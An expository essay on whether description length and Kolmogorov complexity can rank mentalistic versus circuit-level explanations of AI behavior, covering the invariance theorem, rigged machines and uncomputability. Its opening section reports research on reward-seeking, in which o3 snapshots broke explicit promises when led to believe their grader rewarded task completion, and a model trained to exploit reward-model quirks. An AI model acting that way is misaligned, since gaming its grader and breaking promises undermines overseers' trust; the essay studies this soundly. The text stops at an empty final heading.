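# Description length and the choice of vocabulary in ranking explanations of AI behavior

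## Two kinds of explanation and what it means for one to be shorter

People explain the behavior of AI systems in two different vocabularies. A mentalistic account describes the system in terms of beliefs, goals and preferences, as people do when they explain one another. A circuit-level account describes the network's internal components and the connections between them. Many researchers and philosophers tend to prefer the shorter account, and mathematicians have made "shorter" exact by counting the bits needed to write something down. Most of the difficulty in comparing the accounts arises because that count depends on the language they are written in.

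A study from July 2026 gives a mentalistic explanation of a model's behavior. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of OpenAI's model o3 on invented memos and articles. The first copy's documents implied that its grader (the automated process that scores a model's outputs) rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The second copy's documents implied the reverse. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that a late snapshot of o3, from a training run without safety training, broke an explicit promise 87% of the time when trained on the first set of documents and 9% when trained on the second. The paper attributes the gap to the model's beliefs about what its grader rewards.

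That explanation takes about a line: the model has a belief about what its grader rewards, and it acts accordingly. The team calls this reward-seeking. The same line, with "somewhat" added, covers an earlier snapshot of o3, where the figures were 40% and 24%. In preliminary trials, where the documents described only one party's wishes, a model that the team had trained to please OpenAI's leadership switched to a different coding style after reading that EU law favored it. The model's written reasoning showed that it switched because it had concluded that the leadership must endorse the law. The mentalistic explanation of that model therefore needs one more belief, which makes it one clause longer.

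A language model is a neural network, which consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, that are fixed after training, and a recipe of arithmetic that uses them to turn an input text into a prediction of the next word or word fragment. Each new input produces its own intermediate numbers, called activations, on the way to the output. A circuit-level account of the broken promises would identify the activation patterns that represent the grader and the promise, and trace how they strengthen or weaken other patterns until the model uses the forbidden tool. Someone would then have to check the tracing by suppressing a pattern and seeing whether the model keeps its promise.

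Højmark and colleagues measure behavior from the outside and offer no explanation of this sort for o3. They do cite fragments of one for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, whose activations differ between training environments that are easy to cheat and those that are hard. When researchers pushed the activations away from the pattern for the grader, the model's behavior changed and its reward in training fell.

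A year earlier, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) came closer to a whole account in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied a model that researchers had deliberately trained to cater to the known quirks of a reward model, which is a network that grades responses. They rewrote part of the studied model's computation in terms of 10 million "features", units that are each active on few inputs and often stand for a recognizable concept. One feature, which stood for the reward model's quirks, was active in all 100 short dialogs in a set, but in only one of 100 when the same text appeared without the dialog format. The reward model supposedly gave higher scores to poems with an extra verse about the poem itself. Suppressing this feature and related ones cut the chance that the studied model would start such a verse from about 48% to about 12%.

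Another quirk was a tendency to include chocolate in recipes, and tracing it gave a different result. When the model recommended chocolate for soup, most of the contribution came from ordinary cooking features connected directly to the word "chocolate". The features for the reward model's quirks contributed only weakly, though suppressing them did change the answer to "vegetables". "It wants to please the reward model" covers the poem and the soup in the same seven words. The circuit-level account has to explain each separately, and the extra length describes how the two habits differ.

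### Behavior, bits and programs

The lengths of the two accounts can be compared only if both explain the same data. Here the data is the system's behavior, recorded as a list of inputs with the output the system gave for each. In the promise experiment, the list has about 300 runs for each set of documents, and what matters in each run is whether the model kept its promise.

A bit is a 0 or a 1, the answer to one yes-or-no question. Recording 600 runs, with 0 for "kept" and 1 for "broke", takes 600 bits. Three bits can distinguish eight cases, and in general *k* bits can distinguish 2^*k*. A code is an agreed table that assigns a different string of bits to each thing one might want to write down. In most useful codes, no string is the beginning of another, so a reader always knows where each one ends.

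In any code, at most 2^*k* rules can have descriptions of *k* bits or fewer. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), a paper on how learning systems generalize, calls this scarcity. A language that gives one rule a short description therefore has fewer short descriptions left for the others.

A program is a description of data that a machine can follow to produce the data. "Write 01 thirty-two times" is an informal English program for a string of 64 digits, and it is much shorter than the string. If the 64 digits come from coin tosses, the program usually can't do better than copy them out. A universal machine is a computer that can run any program written for any other computer, once it has an interpreter, which is software that translates the program. An ordinary laptop would be a universal machine if its memory were unlimited. The choice of universal machine therefore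 affects how long descriptions are, but not which outputs programs can produce.

### Why people rank explanations by length

The preference for the simpler theory, other things being equal, is old and usually called Occam's razor. Description length gives a way to measure simplicity. The usual version, minimum description length, adds the bits needed to state a model to the bits needed to state the data with the model's help, and picks the model with the smallest total. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) presents this as an implementation of the razor, since a more complicated model is preferred only if it shortens the description of the data by more bits than it adds.

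Part of the justification for trusting short descriptions is that there are so few short rules that one of them will rarely match a large body of data by luck. But the argument works equally well for any set of short rules, provided that someone fixed the set before looking at the data, so it gives no reason to prefer one description language to another.

A second motive concerns understanding. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) treats understanding as compression, and adds that a compact model is easier to store, handle and share. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, similarly say that a system has structure to the extent that one can state the process behind it in fewer bits than the observations. They also give a counterexample to equating compression with understanding. A zip file is shorter than the document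 inside it, but having the zip file does not obviously help anyone understand the document better.

On machines, the idea has a history of supporting opposite conclusions. The computer scientist John McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, argued that a reasonably brief statement of what one knows about a machine's state may require mental terms. He had in mind even programs whose complete listing is on the desk, because the program's current state is usually hidden and a full simulation might be "a billion times too slow". Among possible ascriptions he preferred the one with the fewest beliefs that still accounts for what the machine does. (The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which predicts a system by treating it as a rational agent, belongs to the same family.)

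Skeptics about machine minds also appeal to simplicity, but they reach a different conclusion. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) reconstruct their argument that a language model's training to predict the next word already explains what it writes, so beliefs are unnecessary and a theory without them is simpler.

Grzankowski and colleagues give two replies, and both limit what any ranking by length can do. First, parsimony decides between explanations only when they are otherwise equal. "It is just multiplying matrices" is not equal to a mentalistic account, because it fits every possible output after the fact and predicts none beforehand. Second, the two explanations may not compete. Most people accept that a human action can have a true psychological explanation and a true neurological one. If the same holds for language models, the shorter account may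 be easier to use, but its length is no reason to disbelieve the other.

Interpretability researchers, who study the insides of neural networks, use description length to score their own kind of explanation. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) adds up how much it takes to describe a model's parts and how they fit together, and how much it takes to interpret what those parts mean. Its definition calls the first quantity objective and the second subjective.

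### Theory, mechanism and behavior

Simplicity counts for mental terms in McCarthy's argument and against them in the skeptics', mostly because the two sides measure different things. McCarthy cares about how briefly one can say what one knows, while the skeptics count the entities that a theory requires us to believe in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Simplicity* warns against confusing these two kinds of simplicity, which philosophers call elegance (the number and conciseness of a theory's principles) and parsimony (the number of kinds of things it posits). Improving one often worsens the other. By postulating Neptune before anyone had observed it, astronomers added a planet but avoided the more complicated laws of motion that they would otherwise have needed to explain the odd orbits of its neighbors.

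For AI, it helps to distinguish three quantities: the length of a theory as written, the size of the mechanism it describes, and the length of the shortest description of the behavior itself, which does not depend on any particular theory.

McCarthy's example was a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the set temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves it as it is. He ascribed to it three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. This theory is short, and it implies almost nothing about the size of the mechanism, since either a strip of metal or a computer could satisfy it. McCarthy considered this an advantage because the beliefs vary less across possible thermostats than the devices that measure the temperature.

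Some thermostats work by a bending metal strip. The mechanism is tiny and consists of two metals bonded together and an electrical contact. But to derive the temperature at which the furnace comes on, an engineer has to give the expansion, thickness and stiffness of each metal and the width of the gap, and then do the calculation. The resulting theory runs to a page or more.

Chess provides an example of the opposite combination, a short theory that posits a large mechanism. Endgame tables record the outcome under perfect play of every position with only a few pieces left on the board. The seven-piece table that Ronald de Man and Bojun Guo finished in 2018 covers about 424 trillion positions and occupies 18.4 terabytes. One theory of a program that plays from it is "It looks up where each move leads in a table of perfect play and picks the best." This theory is 80 characters long, or 640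 bits at eight bits a character, while the mechanism it posits takes up about 147 trillion bits.

The shortest description of the table's contents has yet another length, called the Kolmogorov complexity of the contents when measured exactly on a chosen universal machine. A program that contains the rules of chess and works backward from every possible checkmate can rebuild all the results, and it is tiny compared with the table. It would run for a very long time, but running time does not count toward length, so the shortest description is at most as long as this program. The length of the shortest description cannot by itself rank two accounts of the same behavior, because it is the same for both. It does set a lower limit on the length of any account that reproduces the data exactly, corrections included.

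Suppose a second chess program has no table and works out each endgame afresh, but always arrives at the same moves as the first. The 80-character theory predicts its moves perfectly but is wrong about how it works. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, the theory has behavioral faithfulness because the outputs match, but lacks explanatory faithfulness, which requires the internal steps to match as well.

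The one-line account of o3 in terms of its beliefs about the grader is a short theory, but the mechanism behind it is enormous, because a system needs a great deal of machinery to absorb a stack of memos and work out from them what a grader rewards. If a network has 100 billion weights (a round number for illustration) and stores each in 16 bits, it takes up 1.6 trillion bits, and describing it as a reward-seeker doesn't make it any smaller. Whether training tends to produce small mechanisms is a separate question, and we can't tell from the length of a theory. At the other extreme, a printout of all the weights would be a complete circuit-level account of a sort, but it would be enormously long, and reading it wouldn't help anyone understand the model better.

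That leaves the length of the theory as written, which is what people usually mean when they call the mentalistic account shorter. It is also the measure that depends most on the choice of words. "Believes", "grader" and "rewards" take only a few characters each because English already has these words. A reader who lacked the concept of belief would first need a definition, and nobody has a short one. Conversely, if engineers agreed on a single word for all the interacting features that lead o3 to break its promise, the circuit-level account would shrink to that word. McCarthy made a related point about the thermostat when he remarked that the internal structure of the sentence "The room is too cold" is "a part of our language, not its". Henri Poincaré, quoted in the encyclopedia's *Notes to Simplicity*, said more bluntly that people call simple whatever their habits make easy to understand.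 When one explanation of an AI system is shorter than another, is that a fact about the explanations or about the language they are written in?

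## Kolmogorov complexity and the choice of machine

Mathematicians faced the same question about computer languages in the 1960s, when Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently proposed measuring the complexity of a string of bits by the length of the shortest program that produces it. All three proved that switching languages changes this length by no more than a fixed number of bits, however long the string is. This guarantee is good enough when there is a great deal of data, but it is much less useful for comparing two short explanations, because the fixed number can easily be larger than the explanations themselves.

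The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x on a universal machine U, written K_U(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x and stop. Many strings are more random than a repeated pattern but less random than coin tosses. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* gives the example of 10,000 bits that are random except that 0s are four times as common as 1s. The shortest program for such a string is roughly 7,200 bits long.

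Conditional complexity, K_U(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that prints x when the machine is also given the string y. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, give the example of a string that repeats a long, complicated passage many times. Its complexity is high because a program has to spell out the passage once. If the machine already has the passage, a program of a few bits can tell it to repeat the passage. If y is unrelated to x, it doesn't help shorten the program, so the conditional and unconditional complexities are nearly equal. The one-line account of o3 as a reward-seeker is short in this conditional sense, with the English language as y.

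### The invariance theorem

Let U and V be two universal machines. Let c be the length of the shortest interpreter that lets U run V's programs, and d the length of the shortest one that lets V run U's. These are the translation constants. The invariance theorem is that, for every string x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c, and K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + d.

To prove this, let p be the shortest program that prints x on V, and put the interpreter in front of it. U reads the interpreter and then behaves like V, so it reads p and prints x. The combined program has c + K_V(x) bits, so the shortest program for x on U can't be longer than that. Swapping the machines gives the bound in the other direction. Neither constant depends on x, because the interpreter is the same whatever program follows it.

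Let A and B be two explanations, each written as a string of bits. Moving from U to V can lengthen A by at most d and shorten B by at most c, so the gap K(A) − K(B) can rise by up to c + d. By the same reasoning, it can fall by up to c + d. If A is shorter than B on U, it is certain to be shorter on V only if it is shorter on U by more than c + d, the sum of the two translation constants.

Suppose each interpreter takes 300 bits and the complexities are as follows (the numbers are invented, since no general method can compute K).

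| | On U | On V |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 900 bits | 1,100 bits |
| Explanation B | 1,200 bits | 950 bits |

A is 300 bits shorter than B on U but 150 bits longer on V, although neither length has changed by more than the theorem allows. If B had needed 1,600 bits on U, A would still have been shorter on V, because A would need at most 1,200 bits there and B at least 1,300. With a smaller gap on U, A might still be shorter on V, but one would have to work out the lengths on V to know.

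### A machine that prints any string from one bit

Translation constants have no upper limit. Müller (2010), in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, shows this with a machine rigged to print a string s, the result of a million coin tosses. On an ordinary universal machine, which Müller calls U_nice, the shortest program for s almost certainly has about a million bits. If the first bit of its program is 0, the rigged machine, U_bad, prints s and stops. If the bit is 1, it runs the rest of the program exactly as U_nice would.

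U_bad is universal because it can run any U_nice program with a 1 added in front. Yet the complexity of s on U_bad is one bit. The theorem permits this because it requires only that the translation constants be finite and the same for every string. U_bad needs only the single bit 1 to imitate U_nice, while U_nice needs about a million bits to imitate U_bad because its interpreter must contain s.

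Short descriptions are scarce, as the counting argument showed, but rigging U_bad to give s the shortest description of all has little effect on the other strings. Each of them is exactly one bit more complex on U_bad than on U_nice, so they keep their order.

Anyone who dislikes a ranking can therefore reverse it by building the losing explanation into the machine. Delahaye and Zenil (2008), in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity*, state that whenever one string is simpler than another on some universal machine, the order is reversed on some other universal machine. If a complete circuit-level account of o3's broken promises were built into the machine, that account would take one bit to express and "it is a reward-seeker" would take more.

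Rathmanner and Hutter call such cases "more of a philosophical nuisance", since nobody could rig a machine in favor of a string without knowing the string beforehand. They propose admitting only natural machines, those that have a short interpreter on an agreed reference machine. U_bad fails this test if the reference is U_nice. But if the reference is U_bad, both machines pass, and the interpreter for U_nice is one bit long. Rathmanner and Hutter admit that no reference machine has been agreed on, and that choosing the most natural one would be circular. Goertzel (2020), in *Grounding Occam's Razor in a Formal Theory of Simplicity*, similarly objects that finding the simplest machine would require a measure of simplicity.

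It is still useful to ask whether someone chose the language knowing the string beforehand. English speakers did not coin "wants" with o3 in mind, so at least nobody made the word short to make o3's behavior easier to describe. Interpretability researchers, by contrast, fit their features to the model under study, so an account that counts each feature as one term uses a language built with knowledge of what it describes.

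### Very small machines

A more practical way to keep hidden strings out is to use a machine too small to contain them. *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic* (Tromp, 2006) offers very compact interpreters as a basis for measuring complexity. Binary lambda calculus is a programming language with almost no vocabulary. A program can only define a function, apply one function to another, or refer to a function's input. According to the IOCCC, a contest for deliberately obscure C programs, an interpreter for the language takes 650 bytes in C and only 232 bits (29 bytes) in binary lambda calculus. Justine Tunney (2022) wrote one in 383 bytes of machine code for an ordinary processor.

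A million coin tosses cannot fit in 29 bytes, so this excludes U_bad. But 232 bits is the length of an interpreter for binary lambda calculus written in itself, and comparing two languages requires the length of an interpreter for one written in the other. The C version of the interpreter takes at most 5,200 bits. Interpreters in the opposite direction can be much longer. One Lisp interpreter written in binary lambda calculus takes 163,654 bits, although it includes many features a bare Lisp wouldn't need.

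Even small differences in notation can change the number of bits. In the third version of *The Limits of Mathematics*, Chaitin proves that, for a specially designed Lisp, the complexity of a string is at most its length, plus the complexity of that length, plus 441 bits. In the alternative version, the 441 becomes 525. A short routine that appears in both versions is four characters longer, at seven bits each, in the dialect that writes a function call as (f) instead of f.

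A difference of 84 bits is trivial for a data file, but it is nearly a third of the length of an explanation like "It wants to please the reward model", which takes 280 bits (35 characters at eight bits each).

To avoid picking a single small machine, Delahaye and Zenil ran all 4,096 Turing machines with two states and two symbols (idealized computers that read and write on a tape) and the 256 simplest cellular automata (rows of cells that change according to their neighbors). They counted how often each three-bit string appeared, and grouped strings that are mirror images of each other or have their 0s and 1s swapped. The groups had the same order of frequency in both families, with 000 and 111 the most frequent. This is encouraging, but there are only three groups, and two unrelated rankings of three things agree one time in six.

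### Averaging over machines

Müller tried to average over all universal machines, giving little weight to the unnatural ones. The idea comes from the fact that U_bad needs only one bit to simulate U_nice, while U_nice needs about a million bits to simulate U_bad. If unnatural machines are generally hard to simulate, a process in which machines simulate one another at random should seldom arrive at one.

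Müller makes the process exact. After a universal machine reads one bit of its program, it may behave like a different machine. Feeding it random bits, except any that would make it stop being universal, therefore produces a random walk between universal machines. If the share of time the walk spends at each machine settled to a fixed value, those shares would be natural weights for an average over the machines.

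The long-run proportions do not settle. Müller constructs an endless series of universal machines, M1, M2, M3 and so on, where M1 reads one bit, M2 reads two, and so forth. If all the bits that a machine reads are 0, it turns into an ordinary universal machine. Otherwise it turns into the next machine in the series. The chance of staying in the series is 1/2 at M1, 3/4 at M2 and 7/8 at M3. The product of these chances over the whole series is about 0.289, so a walk that begins at M1 has at least that probability of never returning to M1. If the proportions settled, the walk would be certain to return.

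Smaller families of machines can have settled proportions, and Müller gives an example, but then one has to choose the family. Müller also proves that no such family is uniquely right. One can use any computable scheme to rename the strings that the whole family prints. The machines still simulate one another and their proportions still settle, but the probabilities now belong to different strings. Müller compares this to describing a box of gas, where one can list the particles' positions before or after their velocities. The philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented color word "grue" raises a related difficulty for ordinary language.

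Müller concludes that every attempt to get rid of the constants must fail. The theorems cover only Müller's own construction, and the argument that all other attempts fail is informal. It is a good argument, though, because a method based only on what machines can compute cannot distinguish original names from new ones. One can still choose a machine on outside grounds, such as what its users already know.

 

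### Counting every program

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, objects to a different feature of K, which is that only the shortest program counts. A program that draws a room has to put the origin of its coordinates somewhere, such as the center or a corner. The choice takes up bits, but any choice would do, so Soares argues that those bits should not count as complexity.

In *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead*, Soares (2022) therefore weights each n-bit program by 2^−n, adds up the weights of all programs that produce the same result, and takes minus the base-2 logarithm of the total to get a score in bits. Two 17-bit programs then count the same as one 16-bit program. Suppose one 4-bit program predicts a 0 and three 5-bit programs predict a 1. Under K, the 0 ranks first, with 4 bits to the 1's 5. Under the summed score, the 1 ranks first, with about 3.4 bits to the 0's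 4, because its total weight of 3/32 is more than 1/16.

Circuit-level accounts might seem to have the most to gain. A list of 20 interacting features has to be in some order, and specifying that order takes about 61 bits.

For finite strings, however, the coding theorem limits the gain to a constant that depends on the language and not on the string. The total can't give a higher complexity than K does, since it includes the shortest program. It can't give a much lower one either, because many long programs for x guarantee a single short one. If all programs run side by side, x can receive a new codeword each time the combined weight of the programs that have printed it passes another power of one half, with a length of about the corresponding power. One fixed decoder can rebuild the table of codewords and use it to recover x from its codeword. With the 20 features, a program can save most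 of the 61 bits by listing them in a standard order and using a code that takes advantage of that order.

Commenters told Soares that specialists already knew this, and that the constant bound does not hold for infinite sequences. Soares accepted the bound for finite strings but replied that even a constant of 10 bits allows probabilities to differ by a factor of 1,024. Either way, the total is still taken over the programs of one chosen language. On U_bad, the program 0 alone contributes 1/2, so the million coin tosses are assigned less than one bit.

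### Long data and short theories

With enough data, the choice between ordinary languages hardly matters. If someone records a billion bits of a system's behavior, moving from binary lambda calculus to C can add at most 5,200 bits to the complexity of the record, or about 0.0005% of its length. But Romano, Sigman and Figueira (2013) study the short sequences that people produce when they try to be random, and in *LT²C²* they call the same constant "a fundamental problem" for their purposes. Grünwald likewise warns that with small samples the winning hypothesis may depend on the syntax of the programming language.

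Explanations of AI systems are usually short. The sentence about the reward model is 280 bits long, and the C interpreter is more than 18 times that length. Even the data can be short. The record of which promises the late snapshot of o3 kept and broke takes 600 bits.

Collecting more runs helps only if the explanations make different predictions. If they fit equally well, their total description lengths differ only by the difference in the explanations' own lengths, however many runs there are. If one fits worse, its errors add to its total with every run and eventually outweigh any constant, but it then loses mainly because of those errors rather than its own length.

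Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) explains why the theorem is less reassuring than it sounds. For any two fixed machines, the complexity per bit of a growing sequence converges to the same value on both. But if the sequence is fixed first and the machines are chosen afterward, the difference in complexity "can be literally anything". People who argue over explanations of a model are in the second situation, because they already have the mentalistic and circuit-level accounts and disagree about the vocabulary.

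Even when a rival explanation is far shorter than a circuit-level account in English, it is guaranteed to stay shorter in another language only if its lead exceeds the translation constants between the two languages, and nobody knows those constants for English. A short program can print "It wants to please the reward model" on any ordinary computer, but getting predictions out of the sentence requires an interpreter that encodes what English speakers know about wanting and pleasing. The best working interpreters of that kind are language models, which can take up more than a trillion bits. A far shorter interpreter may exist, but until someone finds it, a lead of a billion bits in English does not guarantee a lead in a language without mental terms.

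Rathmanner and Hutter address the problem of short data by adding background knowledge, in the extreme case all of science, either in front of the data or as the free string y. This makes the whole sequence long, so predictions should depend little on the machine. The method works if everyone settles on a machine before looking at the background knowledge and the data. It does not protect a ranking from someone who chooses the machine afterward, since U_bad can print the string it was built to favor whatever y is. Another problem with relying on long data is that, as Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, no computable approximation converges in the way the ideal method does.

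### Occam's razor without a preferred machine

Many people hope that this mathematics will justify Occam's razor. Solomonoff's method of prediction weights programs by length, as Soares's total does, and it eventually makes the right predictions for any sequence that a computer could generate. That success does not by itself show that the method works because it favors short programs.

Sterkenburg disputes this. The guarantee holds because the method gives every computable hypothesis some weight above zero, and it would hold for many other ways of distributing the weight. Sterkenburg also shows that one can define exactly the same class of predictors by feeding the machine bits from sources other than a fair coin, in which case a program's weight no longer corresponds to its length. So it is unclear what the preference for simplicity adds.

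In practice, data is limited, and the initial weights strongly affect a method's early predictions. A preference for short programs helps if the truth is short in the chosen language. But every method of prediction favors whatever is short in some language or other, so "prefer the simpler hypothesis" is empty advice until someone specifies the language. Sterkenburg allows that there may be good arguments for one universal machine over the rest, but remarks that they "look suspiciously like arguments for particular inductive biases", meaning particular assumptions about the world.

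Likewise, anyone who thinks a mentalistic account of a model is more likely to be true because it is shorter must also assume that accounts that are short in the vocabulary of beliefs and goals tend to be true of AI systems. That is a claim about AI systems, and the invariance theorem provides no evidence for it.

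## Why the shortest description cannot be computed

Choosing a universal machine defines "the shortest description" but doesn't provide a way to find it. For any such machine, no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. People can measure the length of an explanation they have written, but in general they can't determine the length of the shortest one.

Running every program, from shortest to longest, until one prints the string doesn't always work, because some programs run forever. A program that is still running after a year might print the string tomorrow or might never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will stop. Another method might avoid running the programs, so ruling out every method takes a different argument, which grew out of a puzzle about English.

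### A proof from Berry's paradox

Bertrand Russell credited the puzzle to G. G. Berry, a librarian at Oxford. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, presents a version that measures descriptions in syllables. "Fifty-two" describes a number in three syllables. English has finitely many syllables, so only finitely many numbers can be described in 20 syllables or fewer, and there must be a smallest number that cannot be described this way. But "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less" describes that number in 19 syllables.

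In English, one can blame the contradiction on the vagueness of "described". Programs have no such vagueness, so some other assumption must be false. Suppose a program called COMPLEXITY returns K(x) for any string x and is a million bits long.

1. Write a second program that contains COMPLEXITY, goes through all strings from the shortest up, and prints the first one whose complexity is at least 2 million bits.
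2. This search must end. Only finitely many programs are shorter than 2 million bits, and each prints at most one string, so some string needs a longer program.
3. The second program needs a million bits for COMPLEXITY, perhaps 1,000 for the search, and 21 to write the number 2 million in binary. That makes about 1,001,021 bits.
4. A program of about a million bits therefore prints a string that no program under 2 million bits can print. This is impossible, so COMPLEXITY cannot exist.

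Making COMPLEXITY longer doesn't help, because we can always raise the target. Raising it from 2 million to 2 billion adds only 10 bits to the second program.

The same argument limits programs that only compute a lower bound on K(x). *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (Shen, 2015) proves that the bounds any such program returns stay below some fixed constant, however complex the strings become. If they didn't, the program could replace COMPLEXITY in the search.

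Upper bounds are easier to find, since the length of any program that prints x is one. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) describes how to improve the bound by running all the candidate programs for a limited time, recording the length of the shortest one that has printed x, then raising the limit and repeating. The recorded length never increases and eventually reaches K(x). But there is no general way to tell when it has, because a test for that would make K computable.

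### Chaitin's theorem

In the 1970s Chaitin showed that there is also a limit to proving, one string at a time, that particular strings are complex. Take a formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules exact enough for a computer to list all the theorems, and assume that its theorems are true. Then there is a number L such that the system cannot prove "K(x) > L" for any particular string x, although the statement is true of all but finitely many strings.

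The proof replaces COMPLEXITY with the program that lists the theorems. A second program searches the list until it finds a theorem of the form "K(x) > n", and prints x. Its length is fixed apart from the few bits needed to write n. If n is larger than the second program's length, that program would print a string too complex for it to print, so the list cannot contain such a theorem.

The size of L depends on the system and the machine. For the special Lisp in *The Limits of Mathematics*, Chaitin shows that a system of complexity N cannot prove that any specific expression has complexity above N + 1127 bits. Shen gives 100,000 bits as a rough ceiling on L for most natural choices. If someone tosses a coin a million times, the resulting string almost certainly has complexity above 100,000 bits, but neither formal arithmetic nor set theory can prove it. The same is true of the million tosses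 built into Müller's rigged machine.

Chaitin also drew the broader conclusion that axioms of complexity N cannot yield a theorem much more complex than N. *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability* (2023) points out that this doesn't follow, because short axioms prove "x = x" for every string x, however complex, even though they can't prove that x is complex. According to *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010), Panu Raatikainen's main objection to Chaitin's interpretation was that the bound on provable complexity depends strongly on the choice of machine, so the choice of vocabulary affects this limit too.

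### What counting can establish

Suppose a mentalistic account of some behavior takes 900 bits and the best circuit-level account so far takes 1,500, both written in the same language and including corrections for errors. The shortest mentalistic account then takes at most 900 bits, and the shortest circuit-level account at most 1,500. We can't tell from these upper bounds which minimum is lower, because there may be a circuit-level account of 700 bits that nobody has thought of.

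To rule out that possibility, someone would have to prove that every circuit-level account takes more than 900 bits. The mentalistic account already reproduces the behavior in 900 bits, so the complexity of the behavior itself can't set a lower limit meaningfully above 900. The proof would therefore have to use some restriction on what counts as a circuit-level account. If researchers may describe a component by any program they like, there is no such restriction, and the minimum length is uncomputable for the same reason that K is.

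For very short explanations, the number of shorter candidates is a bigger obstacle in practice than Chaitin's theorem, which doesn't forbid proofs about small programs. About 2 × 10^84 strings are shorter than the 280-bit sentence about the reward model, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Some of these strings may be programs that run forever without anyone being able to prove it.

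A comparison of the best accounts found so far therefore depends on how hard people have looked for short ones. People have been refining the vocabulary of belief and desire for thousands of years, and writing a mentalistic account with it can take minutes. Interpretability is a young field, and tracing a circuit correctly is hard enough that a team has little time left to shorten its description.

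Suppose the shortest mentalistic and circuit-level accounts of a behavior are both exactly 800 bits long. An hour's work on either kind produces a 2,000-bit account, and every tenfold increase in effort halves the excess over 800 bits. After 1,000 hours of work the mentalistic account is 950 bits long, while after 10 hours the circuit-level account is 1,400 bits long. The 450-bit gap comes entirely from unequal effort. The bias can also favor the circuit-level account, if an automated search spends weeks shortening it and the mentalistic account is a first guess.

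Equal search budgets would reduce this bias, and so would reporting how the length fell during the search. If a circuit-level account was still getting shorter by 100 bits a week when the work stopped, its final length is a poor estimate of the minimum. A long plateau is better evidence that the length is near the minimum, but the length can still drop suddenly. For example, an ordinary file compressor cannot shorten the first million binary digits of π, but someone who recognizes them can write a program of a few thousand bits that prints them all.

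### Substitutes for the exact minimum

File compressors miss the regularity in the digits of π because they detect patterns such as repeated passages and uneven frequencies. Vitányi defends using them to approximate K for natural data, assuming that such data contain mainly the regularities that a good compressor finds and nothing like the digits of π. This assumption is riskier for the outputs of a neural network, which come from a very long calculation.

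Vitányi is much more critical of attempts to estimate K from how often small Turing machines print a string, an approach related to Delahaye and Zenil's counts. These estimates rely on the coding theorem, whose constant Vitányi puts at much more than 100 bits, while the complexities in the experiments are probably below 20 bits.

Another way out is to charge programs for their running time. Kt complexity adds the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps to the length of the program:

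Kt(x) = the minimum, over programs p that print x, of |p| + log₂ t(p, x),

where |p| is the length of p in bits and t(p, x) is the number of steps it takes. A 10-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps costs 10 + 10 = 20. A 15-bit program that runs for 16 steps costs 15 + 4 = 19, so the longer program wins. The halting problem no longer matters, because anyone who has found a program that costs 20 can abandon each rival as soon as its own cost passes 20.

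Kt measures running time as well as length, but the penalty for time is small. If the program that rebuilds the seven-piece chess table from the rules took 10^20 steps, the penalty would be only about 66 bits, and the table would still count as very simple.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior uses the same idea for prediction and gives low probability to strings that take a long time to compute. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) analyzes it and introduces a variant that weights each program p by 2^−|p| divided by its running time. Both priors are computable, unlike Solomonoff's weights, but the paper's methods take exponential time for Schmidhuber's version and doubly exponential time for the variant.

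No method can compute the prior in polynomial time. If one could, we could quickly generate a sequence by checking at each step which bit the prior assigns the higher probability and writing the other. The prior would then predict every bit wrongly. But Filan and colleagues prove that, on any sequence that can be generated this quickly, the number of errors grows only with the logarithm of the length. This bound covers only data that can be computed quickly, and the user still has to choose a machine, which now determines the running times of programs as well as their lengths.

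One can also restrict which descriptions are allowed. If there are finitely many candidates and each is sure to stop, an exhaustive search will find the shortest. For data from a known class of models, Vitányi cites a computable estimate whose chance of being wrong by more than k bits shrinks exponentially as k grows. Someone still has to supply the right class, and the work Vitányi cites doesn't provide any concrete classes.

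Even a finite search can take too long to be practical. In *Less Is Harder Than More*, Simas (2026) asks when an input can be removed from a fixed system without changing any of its decisions. Two cases that differ only in that input but call for different decisions prove that it must stay. Proving that no such pair exists is much harder. For systems given as compact circuits, this problem is coNP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

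Simas's example is a classifier of handwritten digits that reads 16 blocks of an image, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks are enough to determine every prediction on 510 held-out inputs, but 15 are needed to do so over all 4.3 billion possible combinations. Simas could find the second number without trying every combination because the classifier is a decision tree, which most AI systems are not. A researcher who tests a circuit-level account on a sample of inputs may similarly leave out parts that matter on other inputs, making the account too short.

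Given a string of n bits, a computer can produce a list of n² candidate descriptions, up to a constant factor, that always includes one whose length is within a constant of the shortest. For the record of 600 promises, the list would have on the order of 360,000 candidates. But to find the right one, someone would have to run them, and some may never stop.

### Epiplexity

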